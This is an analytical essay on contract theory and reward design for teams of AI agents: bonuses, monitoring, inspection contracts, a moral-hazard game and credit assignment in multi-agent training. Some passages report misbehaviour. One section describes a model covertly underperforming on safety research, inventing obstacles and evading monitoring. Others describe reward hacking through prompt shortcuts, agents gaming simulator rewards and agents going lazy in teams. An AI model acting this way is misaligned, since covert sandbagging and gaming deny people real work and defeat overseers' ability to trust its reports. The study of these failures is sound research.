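Scoring the hand-off itself is cheaper if the developer has a good grader. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of clear notes and 10% of unclear ones. A bonus of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 then gets the coder to write a clear note, at an expected cost of about 0.056 plus grading. But the coder now has a reason to write for the grader instead of the tester. A long note that lists every function might pass even if it omits the one part the coder was unsure about.

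The developer could hire another agent to check the notes, but that agent's effort is hidden too. Suppose reading a note properly costs the checker 0.02, and 90% of notes are clear. A checker that approves everything without reading is right 90% of the time, so reading adds only 0.1 to its chance of being right. Even if the developer later learns which notes were clear, it must pay 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 for each correct verdict, ten times the cost of the work. This bonus rises as the coder improves, because approving everything is then right more often. If the developer adds enough deliberately unclear notes to make half of all notes unclear, the bonus falls to 0.04. Counting the extra notes, the checker then costs the developer 0.072 for each real one.

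*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models this second layer of incentives with a supervisor agent that watches a team. The supervisor can measure the workers' performance better when it makes more effort, but it is self-interested and needs its own contract. Ray finds that the best supervisors should work with the best workers. A developer that followed this advice would use its most expensive monitoring on its most capable agents.

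Agents can also watch each other. In Park and Song (2025), *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, the principal offers bonuses for reporting free riders, payable only if the team succeeds. An agent that expects its colleague to shirk then prefers to work and keep watch, so all the agents work, and in equilibrium nobody monitors. The scheme needs no rents, but a developer would need reliable evidence for each report, such as logs of what an agent ran. Otherwise, agents might profit from false accusations. Itoh's working paper considers agents who see each other's effort and make side agreements about it. These agreements can help the principal if luck affects the agents mostly independently, but Itoh assumes that the agents always keep their promises. If they see nothing that the principal can't see, side agreements never help.

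The developer can avoid reading every note by inspecting some at random and withholding the coder's component bonus if an inspected note is missing or unclear. It has to inspect 40% of notes to deter the coder from both skipping the note and writing careless code. The coder expects 0.225 from the bonus, so inspecting 22% of notes would make skipping the note alone cost it 0.05, but a coder that also writes careless code has less to lose from an inspection. The coder's rent from the bonus covers the cost of the note, so the developer pays only for the inspections. This works only if the inspector rarely makes mistakes and the coder can't predict which notes will be checked. If the developer improved its acceptance checks to reduce the coder's rent, it would also have less pay to withhold.

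A smaller team has fewer hand-offs to inspect, since ten agents form 45 pairs and five form only 10. Ray's main result is that when conditions change, such as the amount of risk or the cost of resources, the principal should change the number of agents rather than their incentives. He derives this for identical agents, so it applies better to a group of interchangeable coders than to a coder and a tester. The result is also purely theoretical. Shrinking a team may also reduce what it gets done, since Shen and colleagues found that teams can accomplish more than single agents, even while behaving worse.

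## Whether AI agents respond to payment for effort

Every bonus and share calculated so far assumes that the agent weighs its pay against its effort. If the coder doesn't care about its bonus, the developer can't use the formula to predict what the coder will do.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen defend the assumption that AI agents respond to payment for effort. AI providers are mostly companies that want high revenue and low running costs, and their agents may make the same trade-off, either because they are designed to or because they learn it in training. They also call the assumption "future-proof" because they expect it to describe AI agents better as the models improve.

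Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example is Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting and let the model decide how long to think. Both changes saved tokens, and they interpret the resulting drop in quality as higher profit for the provider. This is better evidence of how companies respond to incentives than of how AI agents do, because Anthropic chose the settings. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen concede that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the agents' response depends on their training.

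### A game in which help costs the helper

Malenfant tested the programs directly with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, each of two agents has a list of options and can see their values, but not which one is unsafe. If an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2 and the first is unsafe, the right choice is the one worth 8. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe, by paying a query cost k, and it can then post an anonymous warning.

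An agent that queries also gives up the chance to answer an easy question worth 0.35 points. An agent earns 0.15 points for a correct final choice, and each agent normally earns another 0.5 if both choices are correct. The query is therefore like the coder's note to the tester, because one agent gives something up to provide it and the other uses it.

To isolate the effect of pay, Malenfant scripted the other agent so that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a share α of it. The model's own final choice was correct either way. Querying therefore earned it α − k and answering the easy question earned it 0.35, so a model that cared only about its own points would query when

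α ≥ 0.35 + k.

This is the earlier formula for the smallest share, with a cost of 0.35 + k and a marginal contribution of 1. The query cost never exceeded 0.4, so querying always benefited the team as a whole.

Malenfant tried 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each, or 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each model queried. "Just below" and "just above" mean a share 0.05 away from the threshold. The last column is the average gap between the predicted threshold and the share at which the model began to query more than half the time.

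| Model | All shares below threshold | Just below | At threshold | Just above | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | No threshold |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | No threshold |

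Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the agents in the economic models. They never helped when their share was slightly too small, and they helped nearly every time when it was slightly larger.

However, the models earned points rather than money, and the prompt stated what each action would earn. The experiment shows that some models follow a payoff written into their instructions, but not that they would respond to a payment to their provider or save tokens when nobody has mentioned the cost.

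### Help that nobody paid for

Fable queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Opus did so in 46.3%. Both answered every separate question about the payoffs correctly, so they hadn't misunderstood them. In one case Fable wrote that it would lose 0.05 points by querying, and declined to give up the other agent's safety for "a tiny private gain".

Opus's behavior is harder to explain. Its small threshold error suggests that it responds to pay, but it queried less often when its share was just below the threshold than when its share was further below, where it queried about 59% of the time. A developer that raised Opus's share from a low level to just under the threshold could therefore have gotten less help.

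Fable behaved very differently when it played against another agent instead of a script, so a developer with a similar agent may still need to pay for help. Fable queried only 26.7% of the time when the query cost was 0.1, and only 5.6% when it was 0.15. The two agents never both chose correctly, even when queries were free. A query guaranteed the team's success in the scripted game but not in free play, which may account for some of the difference.

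In free play, agents also faced the coordination problem that complements create. In pairs, with equal shares and a query cost of 0.1, an agent that cares only about its own points should query only if it thinks its partner is at least 90% likely to query. In a group of ten, where everyone must choose correctly, it would need to think each of the other nine is about 98.8% likely to query. Opus's query rate fell from 90% in pairs to 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol's rate was still 96% in groups of ten, and all ten agents chose correctly in 68.9% of games.

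Sol's behaviour in pairs doesn't fit pure self-interest either. At a query cost above 0.15, a selfish agent with half the team's reward should stop querying even if it is sure the other will query. Sol still queried about 80% of the time at a cost of 0.25, and its rate fell below half only at 0.35. Querying stops benefiting the pair at 0.30, so Sol's choices were closer to what was best for the pair than for itself. A developer who had measured Sol's threshold in the scripted test would have underestimated its help in free play.

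Some of the smaller models failed for reasons that no payment would fix. OLMo-7B, an open model, paid for the query 76.9% of the time, but it usually couldn't complete the rest of the task, and the information led to a correct choice in only 11.2% of cases.

### Reaching the result without the effort

Malenfant also let models rewrite their own prompts using GEPA, a method that gave each model its past attempts and scores and had it propose new prompts. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

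Muse had found that the unsafe option in the game always had the highest visible value, so an agent could choose the second-highest without asking anyone. That agent could also answer the easy question and earn a full point, compared with 0.55 if both agents queried at a cost of 0.1. GEPA ran three times with Muse and found this rule every time.

Malenfant kept the new prompts and changed the pattern. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions, respectively. Opus reached 100% with all three of its optimised prompts, but two relied on the same shortcut and failed in the same way when the pattern changed. The third included an instruction to query, and Opus kept succeeding with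 it whatever the pattern.

This is a problem for anyone who tries to get careful work by basing payment on the final result. While the pattern held, the agent could already guess what a query would tell it, so the query's marginal contribution was close to zero and no share of the result would have made it worthwhile. The developer got the result it paid for, but couldn't tell from the score that performance would collapse when conditions changed. The developer would have had to vary the task to find that out.

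Malenfant's own optimisation method, CREDIT, replays episodes that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards a query only if, in every version, the team does better with it than without it, after costs. With CREDIT prompts, Muse always queried and always succeeded in all three versions of the game. But it had learned to query even when it didn't need to. When the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one, only 7.3% of its queries improved on the best outcome without a query, so paying for each query would mostly have rewarded wasted effort.

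### What a provider gains from cheap work

The economic assumption that agents respond to payment is more plausible when the developer pays a company. Per-token pricing rewards the company for padding its answers and for running a cheaper model than the customer thinks it is buying. Talgam-Cohen, in *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts*, identifies the second practice as a form of moral hazard. Under a subscription, every extra token reduces the provider's profit, so the provider gains from short answers. Neither kind of pricing pays more for a better answer, although a provider that cuts quality too far will lose customers.

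Sreenivas and Larson work out what happens when the buyer instead pays a share α of the value of the output. The agent chooses a model and a number of tokens x, and quality follows the curve M(1 − e^(−kx)) introduced earlier (here k is the speed at which quality rises, not a query cost). If each token costs c, the agent keeps adding tokens until the last one earns only what it costs:

αMk·e^(−kx) = c.

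If the share is below c/(Mk), even the first token costs more than it earns. Above that, using more tokens becomes profitable as the share grows, and at some point switching to a better model may too.

They fitted these curves to real models. One pair was Meta's Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, working on mathematics problems. The larger model could reach 82% accuracy and the smaller one 50%, but the larger model's tokens cost four times as much. The theory predicted that the agent would switch to the larger model at a share of 0.367. A simple learning program that chose the model and token budget by trial and error switched at 0.409.

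The fitted curves also show how much the buyer loses when it can't see which model the agent uses. At a share of 0.367, accuracy is about 70%, and the buyer keeps the equivalent of 44.6 percentage points. If it could insist on the larger model, it would offer a share of only 0.23 and keep 49 points. It has to offer more because the agent would use the smaller model at 0.23. With another pair of models, the agent would switch to the better one only at a share of 1.33, so the buyer couldn't have got that model even by paying the agent the entire value of the work.

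The learning program responded to the share because its score was its profit. Sreenivas and Larson also had three language models make the choice and told them to maximise profit. All three chose the larger Llama model more often as the share rose, but they spent fewer tokens than the theory recommends. Two of them also used the larger model too often at low shares. A developer could rely on a higher share to increase effort, but a share calculated to produce a particular amount of effort would have produced less.

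### Paying for a closer look

Paying an agent based on its output requires judging that output, which can cost more than producing it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts in which the buyer first makes a cheap check, then uses the result to decide whether to pay for a thorough one.

In their main example, a vendor secretly chooses between three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The buyer can see for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and can pay $0.30 to have a person compare it with a reference model's answer. An answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

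Paying by answer length alone can't get the vendor to use GPT-4o. GPT-4o gives short answers 11% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o mini and 21% for GPT-3.5, so paying more for short answers would favour GPT-3.5 and paying more for long ones would favour GPT-4o mini.

Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only the short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins its comparison. It pays $0.03 for every long answer without inspecting it. The buyer needs the second payment because GPT-3.5 produces short answers nearly twice as often as GPT-4o, so a vendor using GPT-3.5 would otherwise have more chances to earn the $0.47. With both payments, the vendor does best by using GPT-4o. The buyer then expects to gain $1.00 per answer after all its payments, 14% more than under the best contract in which it either always or never inspects.

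The vendor also does well, expecting about five cents per answer, roughly ten times what Saig and colleagues estimate it costs to run GPT-4o. Inspections cost the buyer another 3.3 cents on average. The adaptive contract's gain over other contracts depends somewhat on the prompts. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, it did better in about 90% of samples, usually by 1.5% to 21%.

The second example, which uses 500 real bug reports, shows how expensive it can be to insist on the best model. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. Under the simple bonus formula, a vendor paid for one success would prefer GPT-5 only if the expected payment were at least about eleven times GPT-5's running cost. Most of that payment would be rent, because GPT-5 mini would have earned the bonus nearly as often. Unless the extra fixes are very valuable,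 the buyer should accept the cheaper model.

More tests make the models easier to tell apart, so Saig and colleagues had the buyer run two tests and then decide whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer run the extra eight only if both of the first two passed. When tests cost more, the buyer ran them only if both failed, and at a high enough price the buyer never ran them.

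The cost of inspection can also cancel the buyer's entire gain. Suppose good work is worth 2 and costs the agent 1, and the buyer can tell good work from bad only through an inspection that costs 1. The buyer keeps nothing if it inspects and pays for good work, but without inspection the agent has no reason to do good work.

In theory, the buyer could avoid nearly all of this cost by inspecting very rarely and promising an enormous payment if an inspection goes well. Few vendors would accept a contract that almost never pays, so Saig and colleagues also study random inspections that can only reduce the agent's pay, like the inspections of the coder's notes in the previous section. In one of their examples, such inspections lower the buyer's total cost only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.375.

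### Effort withheld for other reasons

An agent may do poor work even when good work would take no extra effort. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes such a case. OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes dropped working solutions or made up obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when they were presented as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when they were presented as safety research. It didn't say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this.

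The effort cost in the economic models doesn't explain the drop in performance, because the tasks were matched. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, although OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that followed its payoffs closely in Malenfant's game, showed almost no such gap. That counts against Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's expectation that newer models will fit the economic assumption better. This is only one comparison, and Malenfant didn't test Astra. But a more capable model may also have more reasons of its own for doing a task badly.

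Rauba and colleagues argue that contract theory still applies when an agent has goals of its own, such as avoiding replacement. The theory needs only hidden information and conflicting interests, and a principal can change what the agent gains from each action. This is true of the framework, but a bonus works only if the agent values it. Suppose the agent has an objection to the task that is equivalent to an extra cost d, and values each unit of pay at w. The smallest bonus that gets it to work becomes

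b = (c + d) / (w(p − q)).

For the coder, with c = 0.1 and p − q = 0.4, an objection of d = 0.1 doubles the bonus from 0.25 to 0.5. If the coder wants to help, d is negative and it may need no bonus, just as Fable needed none in the scripted game. If w is zero, no bonus is large enough. A developer can estimate p and q from test runs, but it usually has no good way to measure d or w, and both may change with how it describes the task.

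Even p and q may be wrong if the agent behaves differently in tests. Transformer, a news site, reported that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol's did. If a model works harder in tests than in ordinary use, the tests would overstate how often it works carefully.

If the developer buys the work from a vendor, paying for results can still help even if the model doesn't respond to payment. A vendor that loses income when its agent underperforms has a reason to change the model, its instructions or its settings. But the vendor has to discover the problem first. OpenAI had full access to Astra and found the gap only by comparing tasks with different stated purposes. An ordinary buyer that saw 10% of the items completed would probably conclude that the work was difficult.

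Paying for results can also discourage the open refusal that OpenAI would have preferred. If each completed item earns a bonus b, an agent that quietly underperforms expects 0.10b per item, while one that refuses earns nothing. The developer could pay at least 0.10b per item for an honest refusal. An agent that completes 16% of the items would then earn at most 0.06b more per item by working than by refusing. If the bonus is too small for that difference to make the effort worthwhile, agents with no objection to the task will refuse it too.

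## Separate and shared rewards when AI teams are trained

A developer that trains its own agents can set their rewards as high as it likes, because a training reward is only a number in a calculation. To keep both bug-fixers working by paying them shares of the final result, the developer would have to promise them 1.6 times the project's value. In training, it can give each a reward of 1 whenever the project succeeds and still keep everything the project earns.

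A training program can copy the same reward to every agent, which removes the obstacle in Holmström's theorem about teams, where the payments have to add up to the output. The second bug-fixer gains 0.25 by working alongside the first, before any deduction for effort. If the program deducts 0.2, the second bug-fixer works. If the deduction is 0.3, the second bug-fixer stays idle, which is also best for the project.

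Rents don't matter either. Many training methods sample a group of attempts, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by a measure of the spread, as Zhao, Hu and colleagues do in *Stronger-MAS* (2025). Multiplying every reward by ten then has no effect, so only the relative sizes of the reward's parts matter, such as the reward for success compared with the deduction for each token. If the developer deducts nothing, effort doesn't lower the agent's reward, and the agent has no economic reason to shirk.

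The developer still has to pay for the computing and also needs a reward that points each agent towards the team's goal, doesn't depend too much on luck, and is hard to earn without helping.

### Rules for assigning credit

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews methods that assign credit to anything from a single token to a whole agent.

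Write R for the team's result. Under a *shared reward*, every agent i receives

rᵢ = R.

A shared reward trains all the agents toward the team's goal, but it also makes each agent's reward depend on how the others did. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) notes that a bad agent still receives praise when its team does well. Suppose ten agents write separate plug-ins, each worth 1 if it works, and each works half the time. One plug-in contributes 0.25 to the variance of the total, and the other nine together contribute 2.25. The developer therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to detect the effect of one agent's work from the shared reward as from that agent's plug-in alone.

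A *local score* measures only the agent's own output, as a component payment does. It removes the noise but can reward the wrong behavior. Wang and colleagues found this when they varied the tester's reward in Code-A1. When the reward depended only on whether the tests were valid, the tester settled on trivial ones. When validity counted for too little, the tester produced hard tests only by chance, and it scored 3.94, compared with 7.14 when validity and difficulty counted equally.

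A *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been if the agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, dᵢ).

Here a is what all the agents did, a₋ᵢ is what the others did, and dᵢ is a fixed default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) attributes this form to earlier work by HolmesParker and colleagues. The difference reward is the training version of paying an agent its marginal contribution. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so the agent's best action is the same as under a shared reward, and the subtraction only removes noise. For the ten plug-ins, the difference reward is the value of the agent's own plug-in, which is the same as the local score.

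The *Shapley value* averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. For n agents it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · f(i | S),

where the sum runs over all teams S that don't include agent i. Each bug-fixer adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375. The two values add up to 0.75, the value of the whole project. That is useful for dividing money, but training rewards don't have to add up to anything.

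The table shows what the second bug-fixer gains by working when the first already works. Suppose effort costs 0.3, so only one of them should work.

| Reward | Gain from working | Does the second agent work? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared result | 0.25 | No |
| Own fix only | 0.50 | Yes |
| Difference reward | 0.25 | No |
| Shapley value | 0.375 | Yes |

The local score and the Shapley value both train the second agent to do work that isn't worth its cost.

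Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because ten agents can form 1,023 teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its method as based on Shapley values, but it computes a difference reward for each worker, which is the result of a run minus the result with that worker masked out. It trained a planner and its workers, using one eight-billion-parameter model for all of them, to answer questions that take several steps of research. Each agent's reward combined the shared result, a term based on these differences and a score for valid tool calls.

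The team trained with difference rewards averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained without them. On one benchmark, accuracy was 47.00% without difference rewards, 47.60% when only the planner received them, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when all the agents did. The shared reward stayed in place throughout, so these results show that difference rewards can help when added to a shared reward, but not whether they can replace it.

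### Re-running from the point of decision

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, value an agent's message by running the alternatives. Their system returns to the moment before the message, samples several possible messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each. If Qⱼ is the average result after message j, and every message gets the same number of runs, the credit for message j is

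Aⱼ = Qⱼ − (average of Q over the other messages).

This method could reward the coder's hand-off note without a separate grader. The coder writes the note after finishing the code, so the developer can keep the code fixed and compare versions of the note. If the code is correct, a clear note raises the project's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9. With four runs for each version, the estimated gain would typically be off by about 0.27, which is more than the true gain of 0.2. With 100 runs each, the error would fall to about 0.05. Training doesn't need such an accurate estimate for every note, though, because the errors tend to average out over many tasks.

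Apart from this sampling noise, the comparison is exact only if the system can restore everything that affects what happens next. This is easy when agents read only recorded messages, and harder when one has changed an outside database. Zhang shows that if something relevant is missing from the record, it may be impossible to tell from the recorded text, actions and results even whether an action helped or hurt.

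Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team in which one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other wrote it out. Every method had eight runs per problem, which theirs used to try two plans with four solutions each. Their method averaged 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark over five training rounds with different random seeds. Training with a shared score reached 74.5%, and training with a *critic*, a model that learns to predict how good each decision was, reached 69.3%. On an easier benchmark, their method and the shared score both reached 93.4%.

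All three methods trained the agents towards the same final result, so the gain on MATH500 came from a better estimate of how each message affected that result. The experiment did not test training with local scores.

Re-running may be less useful in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the opening message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a two-agent chain but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the opening message made little difference to the result. A longer chain also spreads a fixed number of runs over more decisions. Eight runs over five decisions leave fewer than two for each, too few to compare alternatives at every decision.

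### Estimating credit from ordinary runs

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid further evaluations of the team's result by fitting a formula to the results they already have. In its basic form, the formula has one term for each agent's action:

R ≈ v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₙ(aₙ).

An agent's credit is the predicted result given its action, minus the average predicted result over the actions it might have taken. This includes the action's effect on agents that act later. The agents therefore receive separate signals, all derived from the team's result.

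One experiment used four copies of a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters). They answered science questions in turn, and each could see the earlier answers. When the reward depended on agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward over training (the area under the learning curve) was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared reward. The final rewards were 0.910 and 0.838, respectively.

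When the reward depended on how many individual answers were correct, COSAC still had the larger area (0.757 against 0.738), but the shared reward finished slightly higher (0.922 against 0.903). The error bars overlapped. Both methods used a single team reward even in this setting, so the comparison didn't test local scores. The experiment used only ten questions, chosen because the agents disagreed about them at first, and it measured performance on the same questions the agents trained on.

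In a second experiment, four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short programs. COSAC's area was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for the shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs. COSAC seems to have sped up the team's learning more than it improved the final result.

Separate credit should matter more in larger teams because a shared reward is noisier there, and Deshmukh and colleagues found this in simulations. The average loss with two agents was 0.116 under the shared reward and 0.125 under COSAC, which gives separate credit, but with ten agents it was 0.125 under the shared reward and 0.102 under COSAC.

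The additive formula can also make training worse. In one simulated game, two agents received a reward of 1 if their choices were both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. No choice was good or bad by itself, so a sum of separate terms could not describe the reward. The additive version of COSAC had a loss of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of choices reduced the loss to 0.084.

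Deshmukh and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method, which did worse than the shared reward on the science questions, with an area of 0.564 when agreement mattered. They explain that in the simulations, the method's extra evaluations left room for fewer training updates. Each paper found its own method best, on different teams and tasks. Zhang warns against building a ranking from results like these.

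### Agents that stop contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* examined teams in which a planning agent guided a reasoning agent and the two shared one reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its steps blank or copied the planner. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and checked how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, while the planner's grew. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the team averaged 51.97 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.08 for a single agent trained on its own.

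This laziness differs from free riding in the economic models because the same model played both roles with the same weights, so neither role could save effort at the other's expense. The paper attributes part of the problem to a formula that averages the training signal over the number of turns in a conversation. Each turn counts for a half in a two-turn conversation and a sixth in a six-turn one. A success in two turns therefore reinforces each turn three times as strongly as a success in six, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter.

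The paper argues that the formula is also easier on short failed conversations, but by the same arithmetic the formula discourages each turn in them three times as strongly, so the paper's explanation holds only for successful conversations.

The proposed fix removes this averaging and adds two rewards, one for steps that influence the next step and one for discarding earlier work when that makes a correct answer more likely. The team's average rose to 58.43. Removing the averaging helped but was not enough by itself. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.34, and the score fell to 47.85 with the averaging put back, to 45.31 without the influence reward and to 50.58 without the reward for restarting.

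The influence reward measures whether a step changed what came next, but not whether the change was an improvement. It can therefore reward an agent for misleading its partner, and the reward for the final answer has to discourage that.

### Dividing credit for a joint step

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) contains the clearest test of who should receive a reward. Urgun and Gungor trained small neural networks to control two simulated chefs in a kitchen divided by a counter. One chef had to pass ingredients across so that the other could cook them. The chefs always split the reward for delivered soups equally, but they learned nothing from this reward alone. Urgun and Gungor therefore added *shaping rewards*, rewards for intermediate steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot.

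The chefs earned an average of 65.6 points per episode from deliveries when they shared the shaping rewards equally, but only 0.4 when each of the same rewards went solely to the chef who performed the step. Urgun and Gungor repeated the comparison with an improved set of rewards that a language model designed, and the average again fell to 0.4 when only the acting chef received credit. The number of useful ingredients reaching the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the chef supplying them no longer received any of the credit.

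The local score failed here because one agent's step depended on help that the score didn't count. A difference reward would credit both chefs with the full value of the step, since it couldn't happen without either of them. This would double the total reward, which would be expensive if the chefs were paid vendors, but training rewards involve no money. Urgun and Gungor likewise chose between reward schemes based on deliveries alone, without deducting the shaping rewards.

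The same experiment shows how easily agents can game a local score. The simulator's original rewards gave a chef 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if nobody had ordered it. Over 150 test episodes, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups, and none was a valid order. Most contained one onion instead of three. Penalising invalid soups stopped this, but the chefs then delivered nothing. They began to deliver valid soups only after the language model redesigning the rewards also made them share the credit for placing ingredients.

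A developer can limit gaming by using extra rewards only early in training. Zhang's survey of team training describes how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, a system in which one agent coordinates many others. The coordinator received extra rewards for dividing work into parallel tasks and for getting them finished. Moonshot gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so by the end the coordinator gained nothing by starting agents it didn't need.

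### Whether separating the reward is what helps

In most of these experiments, the gains came from measuring each agent's effect on the team's result more accurately. Difference rewards, re-running and COSAC all give agents separate signals, but compute them from the same result that a shared reward uses. The influence reward for lazy agents is a partial exception, since it doesn't depend on the result. The chefs' original rewards, which failed badly, were the closest to component payments.

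This doesn't show that local scores always do worse. None of these experiments compared a shared reward, purely local scores and a difference reward in the same team of language models. The language-model teams trained to compare rewards were also small, with four agents in the COSAC experiments and two in Chen and colleagues', and no model in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters.

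Zhao and colleagues trained a coder and a tester with a mixture of team and local rewards,

rᵢ = αR + sᵢ,

where sᵢ is agent i's own score and α is the weight on the team's result. They set α to 1 without trying other values. The coder's own score and the team reward both depended on how many tests its code passed, so the mixture hardly separated them. The tester's own score was the share of its tests that a correct program passed, which trivial tests can satisfy.

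Zhao and colleagues improved training by comparing attempts only when the same agent made them at the same point in the same conversation. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the agent team's score on a coding benchmark from 28.0 to 33.1, while a standard training method lowered it to 24.2. This suggests that comparing attempts fairly can matter even when the agents share the reward in the same way as before.

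They also trained two agents to find routes through a grid. The agents succeeded 16% of the time after training separately and 96% after training together. This shows the value of training together, but it doesn't compare separate and shared rewards, because agents trained together can receive either kind.

None of these studies tests whether a team's reward function satisfies gross substitutes, and no other study seems to. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to describing how agents' contributions combine. It writes the team's reward as a sum of parts, each earned only when a particular group of agents cooperates. A positive part that requires at least two agents makes them complements, which gross substitutes rules out. But the method assigns credit for these parts and doesn't test which kinds of dependence a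 real team has.

Even if a team's reward function satisfied gross substitutes, agents learning from the team's result could still get stuck in an arrangement where the more expensive of two bug-fixers does the work. The same can happen when agents are paid their marginal contributions.
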